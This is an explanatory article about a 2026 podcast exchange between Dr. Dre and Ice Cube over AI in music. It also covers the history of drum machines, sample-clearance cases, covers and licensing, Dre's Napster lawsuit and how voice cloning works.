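# Dr. Dre and Ice Cube's Dispute over AI in Music

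## What Dr. Dre and Ice Cube said on 6 November 2026

Dr. Dre and Ice Cube became famous in the late 1980s as members of N.W.A, a rap group from Compton, California. In November 2026, Dre was the guest on the first episode of *Listen & Laugh*, a podcast that Cube hosts with the comedian Mike Epps, and the two disagreed about the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in music. Dre said that AI is "a whole new level of creativity" and that anyone who does not get used to it will fall behind. Cube objected that AI lets people skip the work of learning their art.

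Sampling means copying a piece of an existing recording into a new one. For example, a producer might take two bars of drums from an old funk record and repeat them under a rapper's voice. A song generator, such as Suno, is an AI system that produces finished audio, often with vocals, from a text request or an uploaded recording. The text request is called a prompt and can be as short as a sentence.

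### The two men

Dre, born Andre Young in 1965, is mainly a producer, who makes the music a rapper performs over and directs the recording. He began in 1984 with a Los Angeles electro group, the World Class Wreckin' Cru, and formed N.W.A in 1987 with Eazy-E, Ice Cube and Arabian Prince. After N.W.A he made *The Chronic* (1992), whose slow, synthesizer-heavy sound dominated hip-hop in the early 1990s. Its lead single, "Nuthin' but a 'G' Thang", with Snoop Dogg, reached number two on the main American singles chart. In 1996 he founded the label Aftermath, which later signed Eminem, 50 Cent and Kendrick Lamar.

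Dr. Dre also made a fortune from music technology. He and the record executive Jimmy Iovine founded Beats, which made headphones and later added a streaming service. Apple (2014) announced that it would buy the business for $3 billion, about $400 million of which would vest over time, and that both founders would join the company. They joined as full-time employees under Eddy Cue, then the head of iTunes, according to MacRumors' *Apple Announces $3 Billion Beats Acquisition* (2014). The brand still carries Dre's name, but by 2026 an Apple vice-president, Oliver Schusser, was in charge of it, and TechRadar interviewed him for *Comment Beats a réussi à rester Beats au cœur de l'empire Apple*.

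Cube, born O'Shea Jackson, rapped in N.W.A until 1989, when he left in a dispute over money. According to Apple's short biography *Ice Cube*, he released his first solo album, *AmeriKKKa's Most Wanted*, the next year and began a film career with *Boyz n the Hood* in 1991. He starred in the comedy *Friday* in 1995 and later founded the BIG3 basketball league. The break with N.W.A was bitter, but he and Dre made up well enough to record together again, and Dre contributed a hit to the *Friday* soundtrack. By the time they argued over AI, Cube had made his name rapping over Dre's productions and had earned his living from his face as well as his voice.

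### The podcast and the record of it

*Listen & Laugh* grew out of the *Friday* films, which Epps joined with the 2000 sequel. The set resembles the porch in the original film, and the hosts planned a new episode every Friday, according to XXL's *Ice Cube and Mike Epps Bring Craig and Day-Day Energy*. In the trailer, they say "We ain't no pro podcasters" and spend much of the time teasing their guests, according to EURweb's *Ice Cube & Mike Epps Bring Dr. Dre and Celebrity Guests*. The show is a poor setting for careful definitions, and some of what follows is probably looser than what Dre or Cube would write.

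*Dr. Dre Defends AI* (Sam, 2026), a report for the music site That Grape Juice, gives 6 November as the episode's release date and embeds the full video. The hosts had already listed Dre among their guests in the trailer of 30 October, so the conversation probably took place earlier.

Dre's side is well documented, as several outlets quote him at length with only small differences. MusicRadar's *This is just a whole new level of creativity*, the fullest account in English, quotes him on people who are mad about "the elevation of AI", where Sam has only "AI". Sam's version also omits Cube's name from an example that Dre addressed to him, but neither difference changes the meaning. Sam's version closely follows the caption of a clip posted on X the same day.

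Reporters paraphrase almost everything Cube said, though MusicRadar quotes one of his questions. The most detailed version of his objections is in French, from the hip-hop station Generations. It credits Complex and HotNewHipHop for Dre's remarks and puts only one phrase of Cube's in quotation marks, "le contrôle total". Its translations are not always reliable. For example, it renders Dre's remark that he could not be mad at an imitator as something closer to "I could not blame myself". "Total control" is therefore best read as the gist of what Cube said, and anyone who wants his exact words needs the recording.

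The outlets also disagree on how sharp the exchange was. MusicRadar describes a clash in its headline, but writes in the text that Cube "gently pushed back". VICE writes that he "pushed back slightly". The Source's *West Coast Titans Clash Over AI* (2026) uses the phrase "heated debate" in its headline, but ends by praising the camaraderie between the two men. The Spanish headline of Qué!'s *Dr. Dre e Ice Cube se enganchan en directo por la IA* (2026) describes them getting into an argument live.

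VICE's milder description is more believable. Its account is more detailed, and The Source's report does not look independent, since its line about Dre's excitement matches VICE's nearly word for word. VICE also mentions a "slippery slope" among Cube's past comments about AI, but The Source presents it as something he argued on the podcast.

### The actor who stays at home

Dre began by saying he was "extremely excited" about AI and loved to think about where it might go in music and film. As an example, he imagined someone paying Cube to be in a movie that used his image and voice. Cube would not even have to turn up, Dre told him, but "you get to approve what they do". Dre asked what was wrong with that.

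This is usually called a digital replica, a computer-made copy of a performer's voice or appearance that stands in for a performance. Dre was making a moral claim that nobody is wronged if the performer agrees and gets the money. Because that claim rests mostly on payment and approval, plenty of people who dislike AI could accept his example.

Cube might be one of them. When he called AI "demonic" in 2023 and threatened to sue anyone who copied his voice, he compared the copying to using a sample without paying, according to XXL's *Ice Cube Warns He'll Sue Any A.I. Creator Who Uses His Voice*. A replica that he approved and was paid for would meet that particular complaint. But Cube is a favourable example, because a star of his standing can refuse a bad contract, while an unknown actor may have to take whatever terms the studio sets. The people who would have worked on set with either of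 them have no say.

Dre then predicted that the only people who would be mad about AI were "the people who aren't that creative". He was wrong, because some creative people do oppose it. Ice Cube, who was sitting across from him, is one. Another is Thomas Bangalter of the electronic duo Daft Punk, who regards making music with AI as a shortcut that stunts the creative process, according to Consequence's *Dr. Dre Embraces AI to Create Music, Criticizes Those Who Don't*.

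Dre may have meant the weaker claim that inventive musicians have less to fear from AI than musicians who earn their living from routine work. That is plausible, but it would not answer the complaint, because losing a job to software is as real a loss for a dull session drummer as for a brilliant one.

### Dre's style and Dre's song

Cube replied with a question. Would Dre feel aggrieved if a producer went into the studio and used AI to copy his style of production? No, Dre answered: he could not be mad about it "as a creative force and as an innovator", and he added, "I would respect that." (In Generations the question is about his style of mixing, which is narrower. Mixing is the balancing and treatment of sounds that the musicians have already recorded.)

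In Dre's film example, the studio asked the actor's permission and paid him, but the producer in Cube's question does neither. Dre gave his blessing anyway, so his tolerance does not depend on consent or payment, at least where style is concerned.

There is a reasonable case for that position. Producers have always learned by imitating other producers, and many imitated Dre after *The Chronic*. An imitator with AI does more quickly what they did by ear. The speed may matter, though, because a producer who copied Dre by ear in 1993 had to become fairly good to do it. Cube later made a similar point about shortcuts.

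Dre also compared AI with sampling. Much of the dispute depends on this comparison, but the accounts only paraphrase it, and they disagree on what he compared. MusicRadar reports that he said AI is similar to sampling. Another VICE article, about a possible N.W.A reunion, reports the stronger claim that using AI is no different from the art of sampling. According to The Source, he compared the current panic over AI with traditional musicians' attempts to discredit sampling in the early days of hip-hop.

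These versions need different evidence. Whether AI is like sampling depends on what each technique takes from older recordings and what it leaves for the musician to do. The comparison between the panic over AI and the earlier panic over sampling is a claim about history, and it could be true even if the two techniques had little in common. If critics were wrong about sampling, that is some reason to be suspicious of critics, but it does not show that they are wrong about AI.

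Generations adds an argument that Dre drew from his own work. Without sampling, he said, there would have been no "'G' Thang", which takes its groove from an older soul record. This is a good argument against critics who object to borrowing itself, because it shows that a method which borrows from other people's music can produce a classic. It does not answer critics who, like Cube, accept borrowing but care about what the musician does afterwards.

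But Cube first asked Dre what he would think if someone took the song itself and "remade it, and made it bigger than Dr Dre and Snoop Dogg". Dre answered without hesitation, "I would love that because that is a part of creativity and innovation." The question, as MusicRadar quotes it, does not mention AI, and "bigger" could mean sales, fame or both. Still, it is clear enough that Cube wanted to know whether Dre would be as relaxed about the new methods if someone used them to overtake him.

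Dre's two answers describe how he would feel, and there is no particular reason to doubt them. They show that he is consistent and willing to accept what he recommends to others. But a bigger remake would do him little harm. He appeared on Forbes's 2026 list of billionaires, according to Complex's *Dr. Dre Is Officially a Billionaire*, and "'G' Thang" has had more than thirty years to secure its reputation. A producer who lives on the income from one hit, or who has only his style to sell, could feel quite differently without being any less creative than Dre.

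According to MusicRadar, the same answer included the warning that gave its article a headline: "You have to get used to it, or you're gonna be left behind." The Source prints these words at the end of a later speech about age, as one continuous quotation. The order slightly changes the meaning, because in MusicRadar's version Dre is explaining why he would welcome a rival who outdid him, while in The Source's he is answering Cube's complaint about people without talent.

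In either place it is a vague prediction with some advice attached. Dre did not say when people would be left behind, or whether that means selling fewer records, getting less work from other artists or just sounding old-fashioned. These don't always go together, since old-fashioned records sometimes sell very well. He also did not say who he meant by "you", which matters because a producer who supplies beats by the dozen competes directly with song generators, while a rapper with a famous voice and his own stories to tell may be able to ignore them for much longer.

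### Prompts and shortcuts

Cube rejected the comparison with sampling, arguing that there is a difference between the creativity of working an existing sample into a new track and just putting prompts into AI. MusicRadar only paraphrases this, but it is the most pointed of his reported remarks because it addresses what people actually do. A producer who samples has to find the record, choose the bars, cut them, change their speed or pitch, fit drums around them and build a song on top, while a person who writes a prompt describes the result and picks from what comes back.

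This is mostly a factual claim about how many of the decisions a person makes, and how true it is varies from case to case. Some producers only loop four bars, while some people who use a song generator rewrite the prompt fifty times, keep one passage and record their own voice over it. Cube compares a good example of sampling with a lazy example of prompting. He could fairly reply that using a sampler takes some skill even for a lazy producer, while using a generator takes almost none.

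His position in Generations is more moderate than his reputation suggests. He does not oppose creators who use AI tools, but he worries that AI becomes a shortcut for people who would never have put in the work to master their art. He is bothered most by computers taking total control of the creative process.

The worry about shortcuts is partly factual, since a person with no training can now obtain a finished song, and the accounts do not show Dre disputing that. The rest is a value judgement. Cube thinks musicians deserve respect partly for the labour of learning, and that a record loses something when nobody behind it has done that labour. The VICE article on the reunion puts his thought as a question: if anyone could use AI to make something, how creative could it really be? Anyone can pick up a pencil too, but a pencil does not finish the drawing, which is presumably why total control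 troubled him most.

Whether computers have total control depends on how they are used. The description is nearly right for a song generated from a one-line prompt, because the person chooses only a subject and a style and the software generates everything else. It is wrong for a producer who feeds in his own beat, listens to the AI's version and throws most of it away.

In another interview, on the radio show The Breakfast Club, Cube said, "Everything is gonna be more vanilla," and expected AI to put many people out of work, according to Fox News' *Ice Cube bashes AI during interview with Charlamagne Tha God*. More vanilla music is the opposite of the new level of creativity that Dre expects. Both could happen if a few gifted people used AI to make stranger and better records while everybody else used it to make records that sound alike.

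Dre replied by asking why Cube cared so much about how the two of them had made records, as opposed to how the new generation makes them. "What if that is just something new?" VICE takes him to mean that it is good if people without talent or skill can make music, but the words it quotes support only the narrower claim that the old way of working is not the standard by which to judge the new one. That is also a coherent value, since it means judging a record without regard to how it was made.

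Dre, who was 61, then offered an explanation for Cube's resistance. He said that "guys that are our age" have a problem with the way younger people work because "we don't wanna take the time to learn a new technology". This may be true of many people in their generation, but it plainly isn't true of Dre, who included himself in the "we" even though he had said in August that he was already using AI. The explanation suggests a motive for Cube's objection but doesn't answer it. If Generations reports him correctly, Cube was complaining about people who learn nothing and had no quarrel with creators who learn a new tool.

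### A tool for Dre, a shortcut for everyone else

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "AI", which in a few minutes of talk referred to an approved copy of an actor, an imitation of a producer's style and a song generated from a typed request. Dre himself uses AI differently. In the August interview with The New York Times, he said that he uses it "to see what it would do with what I just did", as Consequence reported. Hip-Hop Wired's *Skill Issue?* says that he starts from music he has already made and does not rely on AI to supply an idea from scratch.

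Music of this kind is AI-assisted, meaning that people made it and used AI for some parts. Cube objects to fully generated songs, which a song generator produces whole, possibly for someone who cannot play, program or write. If asked about the two cases separately, the men would probably have agreed about AI-assisted music. Dre has been making records for four decades. He can hear when the AI's version is worse than his own, and he knows how to fix it or do without it. This is a creator using a tool skillfully, which Cube says he doesn't object to.

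Dre and Cube each argue from the case that suits him. Dre's typical AI user is someone like himself, while Cube's is someone who would otherwise have had to practise for years. Dre's defence of AI as a tool therefore doesn't answer Cube's complaint about shortcuts, and the complaint gives Dre no reason to change how he works in the studio.

Dre and Cube do disagree about whether it matters how a record is made. When Dre asks why anyone should care how the new generation makes its records, he moves from defending his own practice to defending theirs, apparently including prompts. He thinks a record can be good however it was made, while Cube thinks it matters whether somebody learned the skill. No discovery about software could settle this, because two people could agree on every fact about how a song was made and still disagree about how much to admire it.

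Parts of the dispute are factual and can be checked, including what song generators take from older recordings, whether untrained people use them to make records that others want to hear, and whether musicians who refuse to use them lose work. Dre and Cube were both fairly confident about these things, but neither offered evidence beyond his own experience in any of these accounts.

### How they left it

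VICE, The Source and Generations all report that the two men agreed to disagree. In the same episode, Dre said he plans to leave music alone for a year or two, his first real break since his career began, according to EURweb, which cites Billboard. He said music has followed him everywhere for decades, so much that a storefront or a bumper sticker could start him thinking about the next session. He wants to find out what life is like without it, a reason unrelated to AI. "What if there's something else waiting for me," he asked, something that could feel the way music did when he discovered it.

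The break with Dre may affect Cube more than the argument over AI does. He had told Complex that he would welcome an N.W.A reunion, but only if Dre produced it, and he hopes for a song from Dre for the soundtrack of his upcoming film *Last Friday*. EURweb reports that neither the reunion nor the song is certain. VICE's article on the reunion also raises the question of what Cube would do if Dre agreed to produce the record and wanted to use AI on it.

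## 1982 to 2016: drum machines, samples and who was paid for them

Dre defends AI partly by appealing to history. In August 2026 he said that people who oppose AI sound like those who would have opposed the drum machine, according to MusicRadar's *Dr Dre has words for those who oppose the use of AI*, and on the podcast he compared AI with sampling. Hip-hop developed through the use of drum machines and samples, and both had serious opponents in the 1980s. Drummers objected to drum machines because they were losing work, while musicians whose old records were sampled wanted producers to ask permission and pay them.

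### The drum machine and the unions

A drum machine plays programmed drum patterns without a drummer. On a typical model, the user picks a sound, such as the kick drum, and presses buttons to place it on any of sixteen steps. The user adds the snare and cymbals the same way and sets the speed, and the machine repeats the pattern until stopped. The musician and data analyst Chris Dalla Riva explains in *Stick To The Beat* (2025) that the idea came from accompaniment boxes for amateur organists, which offered fixed rhythms such as "samba" and "bossa nova". In 1978 the Japanese company Roland released the CR-78, one of the first drum machines that let people program and save their own beats.

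Roland's TR-808 followed in 1980 and became the most famous drum machine. It makes its sounds with electrical circuits, and many artists liked it because it did not sound like a drum kit. The LinnDrum, a rival from the same years, played recordings of real drums. It was probably the greater threat to drummers, because a producer could use it on a record that had to sound like a band.

The best-known opposition came from Britain, where people still say the Musicians' Union banned the synthesizer. In January 1982 the American singer Barry Manilow toured the country with synthesizers in place of an orchestra. On 23 May the union's Central London Branch passed a motion to ban synthesizers, drum machines and any other device "capable of recreating the sounds of conventional musical instruments". MusicRadar's *The union passed a motion to ban the use of synths* takes this wording from a history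 by Dylan Jones. Members were particularly worried about West End theatres, where they imagined technicians sitting in the orchestra pit.

Accounts differ on what the union as a whole did. According to Duxson's *The UK Musicians Union tried to ban synths 40 years ago today* (2022), the ban was never official policy, and the executive committee passed a much more nuanced resolution in November. MusicRadar agrees that the ban was never official policy but reports that the committee did vote for one, which stayed in place until 1997 although hardly anyone enforced it.

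An interview from the time supports the milder version. When One Two Testing's *Overtones* (1985) asked the union's general secretary, John Morton, whether he wanted synthesizers banned, he replied that the complaints came from people whose interests had suffered and did not amount to a policy. He considered everything pop groups did with the instruments legitimate, but objected to arrangers hiring two string players and filling in the rest with a synthesizer to avoid paying a full section. He thought a job worth ten people should have ten people working on it. He seems to have expected drummers to become drum machine programmers.

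In the United States, the American Federation of Musicians targeted an individual performer. Don Lewis, an engineer and musician, had built an instrument that joined a Hammond organ to several synthesizers so that he could sound like a band by himself. The union had already reprimanded him for playing alone in a hotel room where its rules required six musicians. In 1984 he arrived for work at a convention centre in Oakland and found the union picketing him. He filed a complaint, lost, put the instrument in storage and supported his family by other means. An appeals court reversed the decision in 1992, but by then his act had ended.

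Lewis had also helped Roland develop its first programmable drum machines. Dalla Riva reports that Lewis had started using a drum machine because the Denver bar where he played the organ had no space for a percussionist.

Morton and the picketers in Oakland understood what the machines could do, and they objected because an employer could now hire fewer people. Dre's explanation that critics don't want to take the time to learn a new technology doesn't fit them.

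### What happened to the drummers

The drummer Hal Blaine had played on 42 American number ones, including songs by the Beach Boys, Frank Sinatra and Simon and Garfunkel. When a reporter visited him for the Los Angeles Times' *Beat at their own game* (2003), he was 74 and dependent on his pension. He said the phone had stopped ringing when "those machines" came in, and he had sold about 150 of his gold records.

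Drum machines were only part of Blaine's trouble. He lost his house and yacht in a divorce, and session work had begun to shrink well before programmable drum machines existed, because rock bands were using their own drummers. Older studio players had once seen Blaine's generation as a threat too, and their complaint that he and his friends were wrecking the business gave the Wrecking Crew its name.

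Other drummers did better. Jim Keltner, who had recorded with Bob Dylan and John Lennon, remained in great demand. Rick Marotta moved into writing music for television comedies, though he knew a once-famous colleague who had ended up at a car dealership. Jimmy Bralower, a New York session player, remembered someone bringing an 808 into the studio and it playing rhythms that he could not. He learned to program it, became the person New York producers called for that job, and worked on hit albums by Peter Gabriel and Steve Winwood. Some producers were embarrassed and asked to leave his name off the credits.

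Bralower's experience supports Dre's position, since he adapted to the drum machine and built his career on it. But Blaine's career declined even though nobody could call him uncreative, which counts against Dre's position.

The available figures cover players of every instrument, so they cannot show how many drummers lost work. *The only thing constant is change* (Pawlo, 2024) reports that the New York union local found 40 percent fewer players on recording contracts for 1983 to 1984. It is an opinion piece in which Pawlo, a woodwind player who used to work for the local, recalled the survey four decades later. The Los Angeles local's membership fell from a peak of 16,000 to below 9,000 by 2003. It counted more than 30,000 musicians contracted for sound recordings around 1998 and 23,500 in 2002. Both numbers are far larger than its membership, so they probably count bookings rather than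 people.

These declines had several causes. Film and television producers were taking their recording work abroad, album sales were falling, and the television variety shows that had employed whole orchestras were gone. As early as the 1980s, studio owners interviewed for the Los Angeles Times article *Record Studios Face the Music* blamed smaller budgets, fewer albums and rock stars' home studios as well as computerized music. The drum machine took work from session drummers, but these numbers don't show how much.

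Dalla Riva accepts that drum machines eliminated jobs but argues that they still helped the industry grow by making records easier and cheaper to produce. He also points out that many hits used both a machine and a drummer, including several that Quincy Jones produced for Michael Jackson. The argument is partly fair, but he compares the industry of the 1980s with that of the 1940s, and much besides the drum machine changed in those forty years. Growth in the industry also did little for drummers if the new jobs went to programmers.

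Drum machines also changed how people played. Spotify estimates each song's tempo and gives the estimate a confidence score. On its playlists of hits by decade, the average score rises from 30 percent for the 1950s to 70 percent for the 1980s. Dalla Riva attributes the rise partly to drum machines and partly to human drummers who began to play as rigidly as the machines. The measure is rough and comes from playlists of favourites, but the change is easy to hear. Roger Linn, who designed the LinnDrum, told Dalla Riva that many users simply kept the preset beats, nearly all of which had four beats to the bar.

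This gives some support to Cube's prediction that AI will make music more vanilla. But the 808 also gave hip-hop a sound that no drummer had offered it, which the unions could not have been expected to foresee. The producer Rick Rubin said in 2003, "Now it's more about the idea than the skill." He meant it as praise, though Cube could say the same thing as a complaint.

### How Dre made "'G' Thang"

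Dre told Cube that there would have been no "'G' Thang" without sampling. Most of the song's groove comes from Leon Haywood's "I Want'a Do Something Freaky to You" (1975). The bass line, guitar figure and main melody are recognisable in both songs. On Dre's version a high, thin synthesizer carries the melody, and that sound became a trademark of his early productions.

It is hard to say whether Dre sampled the groove or had musicians replay it. Reference works usually state that the song samples Haywood. In a 2007 interview for the Los Angeles Times' *The Dr.'s Always In*, Dre said that his records contain some sampling and "a lot of what I call replays", in which he had musicians play the part again in the studio, a practice usually called interpolation. He used live instruments on *The Chronic* at a time when most rap producers were building tracks from samples. The article reports only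 that he "worked a few seconds" of Haywood's song into his own, which could describe either method.

He may well have used both. For "California Love", his 1996 single with Tupac Shakur, Dre played a sample of a Joe Cocker record over a drum beat, brought in horn players to fill out the sound and then added strings. He also remembered a line from another song and hired Roger Troutman, of the funk band Zapp, to perform it. A listener would have trouble telling the sample, the replayed line and the new parts apart.

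The drum sounds on "'G' Thang" probably come from a separate source, which collectors identify as "Uphill Peace of Mind", a 1970s record by Kid Dynamite. That record is most likely why the soul singer Frederick Knight is credited as a songwriter, along with Dre, Snoop Dogg, the rapper the D.O.C. and Haywood.

The words and the rapping were new. Snoop was in jail while Dre was working on the track, so Dre taped a telephone receiver to a microphone and recorded the demo vocal over the phone, with the noise of the jail behind it. The arrangement and the mix were also new, and Dre spent his time on them. He once stayed in the studio for 79 hours. Sometimes he searched crates of old records for five or ten seconds that caught his ear, but more often he played a synthesizer or drum machine with a bassist or guitarist until somebody found a riff.

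So Dre's remark is true if "sampling" means building a song on somebody else's, but if it means copying the recording itself, the remark may be wrong about the best-known part of the song. The difference has some bearing on the argument with Cube, because a replay needs a musician who can work out the part and play it well, and Dre had to hire and direct one. The borrowing in his own song therefore involved plenty of the labour that Cube thinks AI lets people skip.

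### Why a producer would replay a part

A record contains a composition and a master, which can have different owners. Songwriters and their publishers normally own the composition, which is the song's melody, chords and words. A record company often owns the master, which is one particular recording of the song.

A producer who samples Haywood's record copies both the recording and the composition, and needs permission from both owners. If he hires a bassist to play the same line, he copies only the composition. He saves one negotiation and one fee, and the record company that owns the 1975 master cannot stop him. American law allows a musician to imitate a recording as closely as he likes if he makes the sounds himself and has licensed the composition.

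Producers also have musical reasons to replay a record instead of sampling it. The bass, guitar and voices on an old record are mixed together, so a sample normally includes all of them. With a replay, the producer gets each instrument separately. He can make the bass louder, leave out the guitar, change the key without changing the speed, or give the melody to a synthesizer.

Haywood earned a songwriter's share of "'G' Thang" whether or not Dre copied the original 1975 recording. The owner of that recording had a claim only if Dre copied it. The session musicians who played on it, one of whom may have invented the bass line, would normally have received nothing more in either case.

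### How samples came to need permission

In the 1980s, only some rap acts paid for the samples they used. Sampling without permission became legally risky after a case involving Biz Markie, a New York rapper whose album *I Need a Haircut* came out in August 1991. One song used three words and about 20 seconds of music from Gilbert O'Sullivan's 1972 hit "Alone Again (Naturally)". Markie's lawyers had sent O'Sullivan's brother, who was his agent, a tape and a letter asking for consent. O'Sullivan refused, and the record company released the album anyway.

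Judge Kevin Thomas Duffy (1991) began his opinion in *Grand Upright Music v. Warner Bros. Records, Inc* with "Thou shalt not steal". He thought the only open question was who owned the song and the recording. He found the defendants' own letter asking for terms the most persuasive evidence, since nobody asks for terms to use something that is free. In a footnote, he rejected their argument that other people in rap did the same thing. He ordered them to stop and referred them to federal prosecutors.

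The two sides soon settled for a "substantial" sum, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Songwriter Wins Large Settlement in Rap Suit* (1992). Warner had shipped nearly 200,000 copies of the album, and it advertised in *Billboard* asking shops to return the unsold ones.

The reactions in that article resemble the present argument about AI. Dan Charnas, who worked for the label Def American, warned that the courts would kill hip-hop because an older judge could not understand it. Mark Volman of the Turtles, a band that De La Soul had sampled, called sampling theft and said that anyone who considers it creative "has never done anything creative". Dre now says almost the same about people angry about AI. Volman was wrong about a generation of producers, and his mistake should make anyone wary of blaming a disagreement on the other side's lack of talent.

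Lawyers had another objection to the ruling. Falstrom (1994), in *Thou Shalt Not Steal*, criticised Duffy for laying down a harsh rule without reasoning or precedent. In particular, Duffy did not say whether a sample could be too short to need permission. The question did not come up because O'Sullivan's song was easy to recognise.

Even so, record companies now had good reason to clear every sample, meaning to get permission in advance. This was hardest on producers who used dozens of samples in one song. According to Bove (2023), in *Ice Cube, musician who became famous rapping over samples*, the Beastie Boys' *Paul's Boutique* (1989), which *Rolling Stone* described as 95 percent samples, would probably cost millions to make under the later rules. *The Chronic* came out a year after Duffy's decision, and its replays suited the new conditions well. The reporter who interviewed Dre in 2007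 attributed his choice of live instruments to instinct.

An appeals court considered the use of very short samples in a case involving an N.W.A. song. The group recorded "100 Miles and Runnin'" in 1990, after Cube had left but while Dre was still a member. The song uses two seconds of guitar from Funkadelic's "Get Off Your Ass and Jam", a three-note chord played one note at a time. The group lowered the pitch, looped the notes to fill 16 beats and used the loop five times, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

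The defendant was No Limit Films, which had used the song in the 1998 comedy *I Got the Hook Up*. A judge had split a 1,077-page complaint against much of the rap industry into 476 cases, including this one, according to a summary on the law firm Proskauer's website. Bridgeport Music owned the composition and Westbound Records owned the master recording. The composition was already licensed, according to Quimbee's *Bridgeport Music, Inc. v. Dimension Films*, so the appeal concerned the recording.

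The trial judge had found the copying too slight to matter. Courts call such copying *de minimis* and normally ignore it if an average listener would not recognise its source. In 2005 the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit decided that this exception does not apply to recordings. Judge Ralph Guy wrote, "Get a license or do not sample." He reasoned that a clear rule is easy to enforce and that nobody samples by accident. He also did not think the rule would stifle creativity, because an artist who wants a riff is free to play it again in the studio. The court left open whether No Limit could rely on fair use, a separate defence that permits some copying without a licence.

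This was practical advice, and Dre had made a classic album in much that way. It is less helpful to a teenager who has a sampler but can't afford a guitarist. A replay also can't reproduce everything a producer may want from an old record, such as the sound of the room, the worn tape or the original drummer. In a commentary on the case, Cronin questions whether the owner of a recording should have an absolute monopoly on one way of producing certain sounds.

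Eleven years later the Ninth Circuit, whose territory includes California, reached the opposite conclusion. The producer Shep Pettibone had taken a 0.23-second horn sound from "Love Break", a disco record he had also worked on, altered it and used it in Madonna's "Vogue". In *VMG Salsoul v. Ciccone*, Judge Susan Graber (2016) assumed that he had copied it but still found for Madonna, because a reasonable jury could not conclude that an average audience would recognise the source. "Without careful attention, the horn hits are easy to miss," she wrote (quoted in Courthouse News). She read the copyright statute to mean that Congress had never removed the exception for trivial copying of recordings. One of the three judges dissented.

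The Supreme Court has not settled the conflict as of 2026, according to Musicologize's *VMG Salsoul, LLC v. Ciccone*. A producer in Los Angeles may therefore use an unrecognisable fragment without permission, but one in Nashville may not, because the stricter rule applies in Tennessee, Kentucky, Ohio and Michigan. A label that sells records in every state has good reason to follow the stricter rule. "'G' Thang" would need permission under both rules because it obviously borrows from Haywood throughout the song.

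### If someone remade "'G' Thang"

Cube asked Dre how he would feel if someone remade "'G' Thang" and the remake became bigger than the original. The legal position would depend on what "remade" means.

| Kind of remake | What the new record uses | Who must agree | Who collects money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover: a new recording of the whole song | The composition | Nobody, if the musician meets the terms of the statutory licence | The songwriters and their publishers, at a fixed rate |
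| Interpolation: part of the song, replayed inside a new one | Part of the composition | The owners of the composition | The songwriters and their publishers, at a negotiated share |
| Sample-based record | Part of the composition and part of the master | The owners of both | Both sets of owners, on negotiated terms |

Dre could not prevent a cover. Once a song's owners have released it on record in the United States, anyone may record it if they give notice and pay a rate that federal copyright judges set. In 2026 the rate is 13.1 cents for each physical copy or download of a song of up to five minutes, and "'G' Thang" runs for just under four. A cover that sold one million copies would earn the five songwriters and their publishers $131,000, probably in unequal shares, and the owner of the 1992 master would get nothing.

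Streaming services pay songwriters a share of their revenue rather than a fixed sum per play. A remake that became a hit in 2026 would probably earn most of its money from streaming, so the example illustrates how the licence works but is not an estimate of income.

One limit of the licence affects rap more than most music. A musician may adapt the arrangement to his own style but may not change the song's basic melody or fundamental character. Someone who kept the groove and wrote his own verses would be making something closer to an interpolation and would have to negotiate with the song's owners, who could refuse or name any price. If they demanded half of the new composition, for example, a million sales at the same rate would bring them $65,500.

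He might not need Dre's permission. If he replayed only what Dre had taken from Haywood, and nothing the later writers added, he could get permission from the owners of Haywood's song. Sampling Dre's record would be the most difficult choice, because he would also need permission from the owner of the master.

"I would love that" is therefore a generous answer, but it doesn't grant a licence. Dre has co-writers, and the music press reported in 2023 that he was selling part of his music income and assets, so other companies may now have a say and collect some of the money.

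Dre's answer also costs less than it seems to, because under all three methods the writers of "'G' Thang" would earn more as the remake became bigger. Dre also gave his blessing to the producer in Cube's other question, who uses AI to copy Dre's style. That producer would owe Dre nothing, because copyright does not protect a style of production.

In a sense, Cube's hypothetical has already happened. Dre turned a 1975 soul record into something far more famous, and Haywood had to accept that. Haywood received a songwriting credit and the income that goes with it. This is perhaps the best precedent for Dre's view that a remake can be good for everybody, and it depended on Haywood getting his share.

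### Dre's lawsuit against Napster

Dre did not always tell people to get used to new technology. In April 2000 he sued Napster, a service that let people copy songs from one another's computers without paying, after it refused his request to remove his music. His stated reason was that he did not like people stealing his music. Metallica had sued Napster about two weeks earlier with the same lawyer. When Dre settled in 2001, he said he worked hard making music for a living and had no quarrel with Napster now that it had agreed to respect that.

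Some of Napster's defenders said, much as Dre says now about AI, that the technology was not going away and that musicians who fought it would look foolish. They were right about the technology, since downloads and then streaming replaced most CD sales. But Dre was not wrong to sue, because the later services paid for their music, including one that he and Iovine went on to run.

Dre's lawsuit against Napster is consistent with what he told Cube. Napster's users copied his finished recordings for free while he was trying to sell them. A producer who imitates his style doesn't copy a recording, and one who covers "'G' Thang" has to pay its writers. In his film example, the actor approves the copy and receives a fee.

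Dre sued Napster over the music its users took, and his complaint could apply to AI in one respect. Song generators learn from large numbers of existing recordings, and a musician could make the same complaint about a company that copied those recordings without permission or payment. None of the accounts of the podcast shows Dre discussing this. He spoke about what people make with AI.

Cube agrees with the position Dre took on payment in 2000. "If I don't pay for it, that is stealing," he said of samples in a 2023 interview that Bove quotes. In the 1990s Cube was himself accused of sampling without permission, when Fred Rogers, host of the children's programme *Mister Rogers' Neighborhood*, complained that "A Gangsta's Fairytale", from Cube's first solo album, had used the opening of his show.

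## 2023 to 2026: copied voices, consent and pay

In April 2023 an anonymous producer known as Ghostwriter released "Heart on My Sleeve", a song with AI vocals that sounded like Drake and The Weeknd, neither of whom had taken part. Universal Music Group, their record company, got Spotify and TikTok to remove it and called such songs "a breach of our agreements and a violation of copyright law", according to The Fader's *Ice Cube vows to sue anyone* (2023).

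The copyright claim was debatable. A close imitation does not infringe a recording's copyright, and no copyright covers the sound of a person's voice. Universal could perhaps have objected to the use of recordings to train the software to copy the voices. But a streaming service that needs Universal's catalogue had good reason to remove the song, however a court might have ruled.

### How a voice clone works

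A voice clone is AI audio that imitates a particular person's voice. The usual way to make one for a song is singing voice conversion, in which software makes one singer's performance sound like another's. It keeps the words and melody but changes the timbre, the quality that lets a listener tell two singers apart when they sing the same note.

A producer who wants a verse in Ice Cube's voice can start by rapping it himself. The software then separates his recording into parts. *SYKI-SVC* (2025) describes a system in which one component identifies the speech sounds and their order, and another measures how the pitch changes over time. Ideally, neither result contains any of the producer's own timbre.

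The software stores each singer's identity as a set of numbers. To make the copy, it combines the producer's words and pitch with Cube's numbers, and a decoder turns the combination into new audio. The decoder learned to do this in training by rebuilding real recordings from the words, pitch and singer's numbers for each one.

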